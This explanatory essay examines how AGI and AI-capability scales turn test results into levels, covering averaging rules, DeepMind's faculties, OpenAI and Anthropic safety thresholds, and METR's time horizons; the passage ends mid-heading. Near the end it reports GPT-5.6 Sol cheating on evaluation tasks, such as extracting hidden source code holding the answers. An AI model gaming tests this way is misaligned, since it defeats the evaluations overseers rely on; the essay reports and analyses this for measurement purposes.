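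Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a degree. At most about a tenth of the comparison population could get full marks for induction. Full marks for speed require at least average performance on ten tasks. If half of well-educated adults reached the average on each task and the results were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would reach it on all ten. If every pair of results had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would, assuming normal distributions. A typical well-educated adult would therefore score below 100% and, by the letter of the definition, would not have general intelligence.

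The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a co-author of the paper, has since used a different standard for AGI. In September 2026, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived, and Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. Forrester complains that Marcus then turned to ten requirements he had named in a bet, several of which seem to Forrester more like superintelligence than AGI.

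### Changing the weights

Equal weights are easy to explain but still a choice. The next table shows the totals recomputed from the published domain scores under two other sets of weights. The last column shows an imaginary system that earns half the points in every domain.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points for each domain | 27 | 57 | 50 |
| 20 each for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning; 20 shared equally by the other six | 39 | 79 | 50 |
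| 20 each for the three memory domains; 40 shared equally by the other seven | 24 | 44 | 50 |

The second set of weights might suit someone who wants written answers to difficult questions, and the third someone who wants an assistant for a project lasting months. GPT-5's answers are the same under all three sets, but its total ranges from 44% to 79%. It stays ahead of GPT-4, and no choice of weights could put it behind, because it does at least as well in every domain. But it is ahead of the even system under the first two sets and behind it under the third.

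The number of domains affects the weights too. Three of the ten domains concern memory, so memory gets 30 points. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated storage and retrieval as one domain and left speed out, GPT-5's average over the remaining eight domains would be 65%. They acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable.

### What an average hides

A system that scores 90% in each of ten domains has the same total as one that scores 100% in nine and zero in memory storage. The storage tests are held in a new session, after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience, and include recalling a phone number or applying a user's earlier corrections. The second system would fail all of them, and its user would have to explain the same project again in every new session.

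Hendrycks and colleagues use this example, call the condition "amnesia", and warn that the total can be misleading. They also describe how developers work around the amnesia by giving a model a very long text to read at the start of each session, which takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. They therefore recommend publishing the ten domain scores along with the total.

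Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself, because it lets strength in one domain make up for the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, an analogy that favours Fourati's view over their own sum. He replaces the average with a family of means:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, and p controls how much a strong domain can compensate for a weak one. When p is 1, Mₚ is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of the scores. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which a weak domain lowers even more. Fourati's measure is the average of Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. He starts from the 58% total that an earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5.

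| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's low scores under the stricter rules come almost entirely from its zero in storage. Its geometric mean should strictly also be 0%, since any product that includes a zero is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny floor, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. The published 16% corresponds to a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of one hundredth, the geometric mean would be 39% and Fourati's measure would rise from 24% to about 36%. With a floor of one billionth, the geometric mean would be 8%. The tests provide no basis for choosing one millionth, because they award whole points and the smallest score above zero in any domain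 is 10%. Fourati's measure avoids the arbitrary choice of an ordinary average, but its result depends on an arbitrary floor.

The stricter rules also make individual pass marks matter more. Fourati applies them within domains, where GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% under a weighted geometric mean. The main cause is its zero in adaptation, which is worth one of the domain's ten points. A model can earn that point by making fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test. If a grader used that cut-off, a model with GPT-5's other results would score 19% in reasoning with 15 errors and 76% with 14.

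Fourati supports his approach with evidence that human abilities depend on one another. Limited working memory, for instance, can hold back reasoning. Researchers would have to test each pair of abilities separately to learn whether the same is true of AI. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with no memory storage, so this weakness doesn't hold back every other ability. The lack of storage would still matter a great deal to someone who wanted the model to build on its own results for a year.

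Fourati also notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common unit and a test of reasoning can't show whether a measure gives memory the right weight. He agrees that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and he recommends reporting the ordinary average beside his own measure. He and Hendrycks and colleagues therefore disagree more about which number to emphasize than about what to publish.

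### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues give no overall score. They name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Like ADeLe, the framework produces a profile, but each entry is a percentile among people instead of a level from a rubric.

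Evaluators would give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have learned the answers in training. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at easy tasks. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools.

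A system can rank very differently against the framework's sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education than against the skilled adults of Google DeepMind's 2023 scale. For example, in legal knowledge, which is part of the memory faculty, a program that knew more law than everyone except lawyers would rank near the top of the new sample but last among lawyers. The two baselines should give similar results for attention or hearing, which nearly everyone uses all day.

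Todd makes a good case for the older baseline in *Do we already have AGI?*, pointing out that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not randomly selected people. The newer baseline is better for testing whether a system has the general abilities of an educated person, but its education requirement is itself a cut-off. Suppose that 80 of 100 adults meet the requirement, and that a system outperforms 40 of those 80 and all 20 of the others. The system is at the 50th percentile of the framework's sample but at the 60th percentile of all adults.

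### Three profiles and the lines between them

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems. The first scores below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties, so they expect it to struggle in some real situations. The second scores above the median on all ten and should do well in many situations. The third is at the 99th percentile on all ten and can match almost anyone in the sample. They offer these systems as examples, not levels, but readers could easily use them as a three-level scale.

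If a system's lowest score determined its class, a system at the 49th percentile in attention and the 95th in everything else would belong to the lowest class, while a system at the 51st percentile throughout would belong to the middle one. The two-point difference in attention is also too small to measure reliably, because with a sample of 400 people, a percentile near the median has a margin of error of about five points in either direction.

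The description of the second system is misleading too. Burnell and colleagues say it can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, which is true of each faculty separately, but it isn't the same half each time. A system just above the median in all ten faculties matches a person in every one only if that person is no better than about the median in any of them. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, as in the speed example, only about one person in eleven would fit that description. Similarly, 1% of the sample could beat the third system on each faculty, and if these were different people each time, 10% could beat it on at least one.

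Burnell and colleagues chose the 99th percentile for the third system partly because a stricter test would require matching the best person in the sample on every faculty, and the uncertainty in a sample's highest score is hard to quantify. They add that even a system at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny, since no practical sample covers the full range of human ability. Their approach is more careful than the 2023 scale, which requires a Level 5 system to outperform 100% of humans.

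They name three main sources of uncertainty in the percentiles. The first is the quality of the tasks, since poor instructions or too little variety can make results uninformative. The second is whether a test measures the faculty it is meant to, which it won't if success depends on something else or the system has already seen the answers. The third is that an AI system can give very different answers when it repeats the same task. Evaluators can reduce this last problem by running each task many times, but more runs won't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

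### Averages inside a faculty

A profile with ten entries still has to combine many results within each entry. The memory faculty, for example, covers knowledge of facts, memory for particular events, remembering how to do things, remembering to carry out a plan, and discarding outdated information. A model that knew far more facts than any person but forgot yesterday's conversation could have a respectable percentile for memory, and the profile would not show the amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about.

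Burnell and colleagues do not prescribe a way to combine the task results. Evaluators could simply aggregate them or use item-response theory, a statistical approach that estimates ability while allowing for each question's difficulty. Neither method would reveal such a gap unless evaluators also published the results for the narrower abilities.

The choice of faculties affects a profile even without a total score. Neither mathematics nor reading and writing is a separate faculty in Burnell and colleagues' list of ten, though these were the only two domains in which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks. Reading comprehension, for instance, comes under perception. Speed, one of GPT-5's weakest domains, isn't a faculty either, because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but Burnell and colleagues still want evaluators to measure it across all ten.

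Each faculty added to the list also makes it harder to be above the median on all of them. With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, about one person in nine would be above the median on all eight basic faculties, and one in eleven on all ten. The other two faculties draw on these eight, so a weakness in reasoning could easily put a system below the median in problem solving as well. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and say researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

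Their paper doesn't profile any real system. It reports large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and notes that many good benchmarks are public, so models may have trained on the answers. On 17 March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a hackathon on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, to build the missing tests. New tests won't produce percentiles until a representative sample of adults has taken them.

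## Levels that AI developers assign to their own systems

Burnell and colleagues want an independent party to check the tasks and results behind a system's profile. AI companies also publish levels for their own systems, but the company usually defines the levels, runs most of the tests and announces the result itself. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both do this, and at some levels they must delay or restrict a product.

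### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-stage scale of progress towards AGI. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) defines the stages, using a document that Bloomberg reproduced. Chatbots can hold a conversation, reasoners solve problems at a human level, agents take actions, innovators help with invention, and organisations do the work of an organisation.

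PYMNTS wrote that a reasoner on OpenAI's scale solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate, that an agent can spend several days acting for its user, and that OpenAI planned to show the scale to investors. According to Quartz, the comparison is with a doctorate holder who has no tools, and a spokesperson placed OpenAI at the first stage but close to the second.

These criteria came without tests or pass marks. An agent that worked for several days and achieved little could arguably qualify for stage 3. The order is also doubtful, since AlphaFold helps scientists to invent things (stage 4) but can't hold a conversation (stage 1). Goldman (2024) asked in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* where AGI was on the scale. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and none of the five stages matches that definition.

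It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses the stages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a more specific goal, an automated AI researcher. Eleven days later, Anthropic published a measure of its own progress toward automating AI research.

### How much of its research Anthropic says Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one. Anthropic calls the ratings automation levels, or ALs.

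| Level | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional convenience, such as looking things up; the work itself doesn't change |
| AL2, assists | Meaningful help with parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
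| AL5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

Like the autonomy scales based on the user's role, this one rates how people and AI share work. A company's result can therefore rise because its model improves or because its staff become more willing to delegate.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic used its own models to rate its internal work, based on records that included Slack messages. The share rated AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above and none was rated AL5, so at least 64% was rated AL3.

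The word "drives" in Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* is looser than the scale's wording. Most readers would not take a chatbot "driving" research to mean that a person still chooses the task and approves the output, as happens at AL4.

Epoch AI called its own ratings "quite subjective", and the boundary between AL3 and AL4 shows why. Suppose a researcher asks Claude why a program has slowed down, and Claude finds the cause only after the researcher suggests two things to check. A rater could call those suggestions close direction (AL3) or course correction (AL4).

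Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. If the raters were equally generous in February and August, the 26% would be too high, but most of the rise would still be real. A change in the records between those months would be a bigger problem. AI agents leave a written trace of nearly everything they do, while people can settle questions in unrecorded conversations, so the records may overstate the agents' share as their use grows.

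The share also depends on what work is being done. Suppose staff do 100 tasks in February and Claude leads one. By August they have added 34 small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, and Claude leads them all. It then leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, although it hasn't taken over any of the original work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, and some of their work was probably added in this way. A fixed list of tasks with fixed weights would remove this effect, but it would miss new kinds of research.

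### How steady progress can look like a jump

A share above a cut-off can rise suddenly even when ability improves at a constant rate. To see why, imagine ranking all of Anthropic's research work by how capable Claude must be to lead it, and suppose that this difficulty follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Then

share led = Φ((Claude's ability − average difficulty) ÷ standard deviation of difficulty)

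where Φ gives the proportion of a normal distribution below a given point. When Claude can lead 1% of the work, its ability is 2.33 standard deviations below the average difficulty. At 26% it is 0.64 below, so it has gained about 1.68 standard deviations. The table repeats that gain in both directions.

| Ability relative to average difficulty | Share led | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
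| −4.01 | 0.003% | |
| −2.33 | 1% | 1 |
| −0.64 | 26% | 25 |
| 1.04 | 85% | 59 |
| 2.72 | 99.7% | 15 |

Ability rises by the same amount in every row. The share barely moves at first because hardly any work is easy enough for Claude, then climbs quickly as Claude's ability passes through the middle of the distribution, and slows again once only the hardest work is left. A reader might conclude from the first two rows that nothing was happening, and from the next that progress had suddenly accelerated.

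This is an illustration, not a forecast that Claude will lead 85% of the work by February 2027. The result depends heavily on the starting share, which was published only as "less than 1%". If the true figure was 0.1%, the gain was about 2.45 standard deviations, and another gain of that size would take the share to 96%. The work may also fall into two groups, routine programming and decisions about what to research. Claude could then lead most of the routine programming while its overall share stayed near 26% for years.

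Anthropic's records could help test the model. If 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, the same gain of 1.68 standard deviations implies that about 34% was at AL3 or above in February. A very different figure would mean the bell curve is wrong, or that Claude didn't improve equally at collaborating and leading.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels that require the company to act, whereas the automation levels only describe how people work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework, first published in December 2023, sets out how OpenAI evaluates dangerous capabilities and what safeguards a model needs before release.

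OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cybersecurity both refer to zero-days, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. OpenAI defined High in a post on preparing for more capable models, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the definition of Critical.

| Level | A model qualifies if it can do either of these |
|---|---|
| High | Develop working remote attacks on well-defended systems through zero-days, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites |
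| Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |

A model can be rated High for helping a person, but it has to do the work itself to be rated Critical. This gives the boundary some of the clarity of the driving levels. But the definitions don't include a number for "many" or a test for "hardened", so two careful assessors could disagree about a model that succeeds against a few well-protected systems.

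In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a level it applied as a precaution. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra, which it released as GPT-6 Astra, was its first Critical model.

The evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can develop attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it made a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and developed working attacks.

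The expert tests are the most relevant evidence because the first condition for Critical is about unknown flaws. But they cover only one browser and one operating system, while the definition refers to many critical systems. OpenAI reasonably inferred that a model that can defeat two such difficult targets can probably defeat others. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical level could also have correctly pointed out that two systems are not many.

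Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, even some unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI then judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. In its tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Critical level has a published definition, but *Path to Astra* doesn't give a refusal rate that would have been too low, so outsiders can't see the cut-off behind the release decision.

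### Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 currently requires that a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

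Both thresholds are based on what the model adds to human ability. CB-1 depends on how much a near-beginner gains, and CB-2 on whether the model can replace the best experts in the world. A model that greatly helps a competent professional team but cannot replace a leading specialist falls somewhere in between.

Claude Mythos 5 seems to have been close to the CB-2 threshold in June 2026. Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it didn't reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

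Anthropic had recently changed the wording of CB-2. ConductAtlas reports that the earlier version was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new wording appears in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, less than two weeks before Mythos 5. A model that significantly helps well-resourced groups seems closer to meeting the old description than the new one. This doesn't show that Mythos 5 would have reached CB-2 under the old wording, which may have had other conditions, or that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid that result. But the change matters for comparisons between Mythos 5 and earlier models.

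MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the public evidence on the later Mythos 5.1, notes how much Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such tests are slow to repeat for every new model, which makes it tempting to rate one model by comparing it with another. Anthropic did this on a different threshold, for automating AI research, when it decided that Sonnet 5 was below the threshold because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This is sensible if Anthropic rated Mythos 5 correctly and the evaluations measure the right abilities. Otherwise, Sonnet 5's rating could also be wrong.

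### Treating a level as reached

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". Developers often apply the safeguards for a level when they can't rule out that a model has reached it, so the phrase doesn't mean that anyone had shown Sonnet 5.5 to have those capabilities.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes an early example. The company couldn't rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help with weapons that its policy then associated with "ASL-3", the third of its AI Safety Levels, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI went further in preparing for its High level and planned as though each new model could reach it. It applied the same reasoning on 7 August, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)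 that it couldn't rule out that Astra met the definition of Critical. By 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the preliminary evidence had made its work on safeguards during training more urgent. OpenAI decided in September that Astra met the definition.

The case for this practice is that leaving out needed safeguards can cost far more than adding unneeded ones. Suppose safeguards cost a company $10 million in lost business and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model had the dangerous ability. They are worth having whenever the probability that it has the ability is above 1%, so the company would be right to treat the model as High at a probability of 2%.

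That makes such a level a poor basis for comparing systems, because a model with a 2% chance of having the ability gets the same label as one with a 99% chance. The label also depends on the quality of the testing. If two companies have equally capable models, the one that tests more thoroughly may be able to rule out a level that the other has to assume.

A precautionary rule, which moves a model up a level unless the company can rule the danger out, gives the company a reason to test well. If the rule instead required proof of danger, the company could keep a model at the lower level by testing badly. But even under a precautionary rule, the company decides when it has ruled the danger out. Anthropic didn't treat Mythos 5 as having reached CB-2, even though it found the judgement much less clear than before.

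### What outsiders can check

Developers have a good claim to make the first judgement because they have access to a model long before anyone else. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had reached its conclusion about Astra "last night", based on evaluations from the previous few days. An outside body that had to request access, run its own tests and agree on a report would have taken much longer.

Developers that rate their own systems have a conflict of interest, because they profit from those systems. A higher level can delay a release or drive away customers, which gives a company a reason to set the level too low. A company can also have a reason to set it too high, because investors take a "Critical" rating as a sign that a model is very powerful. They take the news that Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research the same way. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in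 the autumn of 2026.

A dispute about Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much depends on access. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also meet it if the company saw AI double the pace of progress, or expected it to.

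In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report, but readers of the public version couldn't tell whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

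More data didn't clearly show which side of the cut-off Anthropic was on. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's later estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, included the cut-off of 2. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

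On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. It makes sense to count expectations because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already over. But outsiders can check an expectation less easily than a test result, and METR couldn't publish some of the forecasts it had seen.

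Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies to accelerate too.

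His second reason is serious and would apply even to a company with no commercial interest in secrecy, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the rating an outside evaluator would have given. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say where redactions had affected the evidence, so readers could learn that it disagreed with Anthropic about the July models without seeing the confidential data. Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to its own staff's. If they can publish their own ratings too, a developer could still act within a day of an alarming result, and outsiders would be more likely to notice the effect of a later change to a definition.

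## How the choice of cut-offs changes a comparison

When a developer rewords a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2, the way the scale turns results into levels determines whether the change could alter a comparison between two systems. Invented examples with small numbers show the effects most clearly, but measurements of real models show them too.

### Distances that disappear

Suppose a scale starts Level 2 at the 50th percentile and Level 3 at the 90th, as Google DeepMind's 2023 scale does. Systems at the 51st and 89th percentiles are both Level 2 despite being 38 points apart, while a system at the 91st is Level 3, only 2 points above the one at the 89th. If the designers lower the Level 3 cut-off to the 85th percentile, the systems at the 89th and 91st share Level 3, and the system at the 51st is now a level below the one at the 89th.

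On a single ability, moving a cut-off can hide a real difference between two systems or make a trivial one look important, but it can't rank the weaker system higher. With several abilities, it can reverse the order. Suppose a system earns one point for each cut-off it reaches on each ability. System A is at the 87th, 87th and 49th percentiles on three abilities, and system B is at the 70th on all three. With cut-offs at 50 and 85, A leads by 4 points to 3. If the upper cut-off moves to 90, B leads by 3 points to 2.

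| Upper cut-off | A's levels | B's levels | Higher average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | B, by 2 to 1.67 |
| 85 | 3, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 2 | A, by 2.33 to 2 |
| 65 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | B, by 3 to 2.33 |

A leads only if the upper cut-off is above 70 and no higher than 87. Designers who chose 90 would report the opposite result from designers who chose 85, and neither group would have a better reason for its choice. The lower cut-off also affects the result, since with cut-offs at 45 and 90, A would be at Level 2 on every ability and would tie with B.

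### Combining the levels

Now suppose A is at levels 4 and 1 on two abilities, and B is at level 2 on both. A has the higher average (2.5 against 2), B has the higher minimum (2 against 1), and both have a geometric mean of 2.

These rules suit different uses. A hospital that only needs scans read would prefer A, but one that needs the same system to explain them to patients would probably prefer B, because A's weak ability would spoil every appointment.

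Renumbering ordinal levels can also reverse the ranking by average here. If levels 1, 2 and 4 become 1, 3 and 4, A's average stays at 2.5 but B's rises to 3, so B has the higher average as well as the higher minimum.

Some comparisons don't depend on these choices. If system C is at levels 4 and 2, it does at least as well as B on both abilities, so no relabelling, weighting or choice between the average and the minimum can put B ahead. GPT-5 likewise did at least as well as GPT-4 on each of the ten domains used by Hendrycks and colleagues. It helps to check for this before looking at any total, because when each system is ahead on a different ability, as A and B are, the total mostly reflects the rule used to calculate it.

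### Errors that add up

Many scales require a system to pass several cut-offs at once. Suppose a system is truly above all ten cut-offs for a level, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it. If the errors are independent, the system passes all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, about 60%. With twenty cut-offs, the probability falls to about 36%.

A cut-off can make identical systems look different. If two identical copies take the ten tests separately, there is a 48% chance that exactly one of them gets the level. This figure assumes that their results are independent. If one badly worded set of instructions caused all the failures, the copies would tend to pass or fail together.

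The designers could allow one failure in ten tests, which raises the system's chance of reaching the level to 91%. But a system with one serious weakness, such as no long-term memory, would then need to pass only the other nine tests, and would do so 63% of the time. Loosening the rule therefore wrongly excludes fewer good systems but admits more with a serious gap.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* counts only a system's worst result in each family of abilities, which makes its rule especially sensitive to error. Adding tests to a family can lower this result but never raise it. A threshold of 0.7 is therefore harder to pass in a family with twenty sets of tests than in one with five, even if the added tests are no harder.

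Errors can also help a weak system pass. If a system is below a cut-off but has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck, a developer who tests it ten times and reports the best result has a 40% chance of announcing a pass.

### METR's time horizon and its success rate

METR's time horizon has no levels, but it has a cut-off. METR gives AI models software tasks and records whether they succeed. It also estimates how long each task would take a person, using timed attempts where possible and a researcher's judgement otherwise. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and that 50% is the cut-off.

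A model usually attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length for a person, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is

horizon at p = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original set of tasks, the longest METR had recorded. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The model therefore looks like a large advance at the 50% cut-off but almost no advance at 80%.

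The choice of success rate even changes which model ranks first. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. The 74% and 90% rows of this table are calculated from the formula.

| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 2 h 42 min |
| 74% | 48 min | 48 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 32 min |
| 90% | 7 min | 12 min |

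A programmer who checks everything might reasonably care about the 50% horizon, since a failed attempt does little harm, but someone who can't check the work needs a much higher success rate. At 99%, the formula gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 7 seconds, although the curve is least reliable at that end.

Neither model's lead is certain. The uncertainty range for the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 75 to 350 minutes, which includes the estimate for Opus 4.5, and the 80% horizons, 27 and 32 minutes, hardly differ. The change in order also depends on giving each model its own β. METR (2026) compared alternative curves in March and found that a version with the same β for every model best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the models' order can't change with the success rate.

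### How far the analysis can move a horizon

The same analysis shows that a model's 50% horizon can fall even when its results are strictly better. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but sometimes failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours.

The failures on short tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, which kept it above 50% for longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length. The 50% horizon fell, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. A scale with a cut-off at 10 hours on the 50% measure would put a model at a lower level because it had become more reliable at easy work.

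Excluding the tasks that METR had made public reduced the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

The task lengths are uncertain as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. A task labelled as six hours long could easily be a three-hour task attempted by someone slow.

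METR also enlarged its task set in January 2026, from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take a person 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. On a scale with a level starting at 5 hours, Opus 4.5 would have gone up a level without any change to the model. METR needed more long tasks to measure the best models, but anyone comparing an old result with a new one needs to know which set produced each.

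### One model and three treatments of cheating

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

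| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating attempts as failures. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting the attempts as successes gives a figure more than twenty times as large, which is far beyond what the tasks can measure because none takes a person longer than about 30 hours. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it is not a neutral compromise.

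The standard rule is right for measuring how much honest work a model will finish. It may underestimate what the model could do if it stopped cheating, because a model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without one. Counting cheating attempts as successes instead measures how good the model is at getting a pass by any means. That matters for security, but the length of the original task is a poor measure of how hard it was to cheat.

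METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

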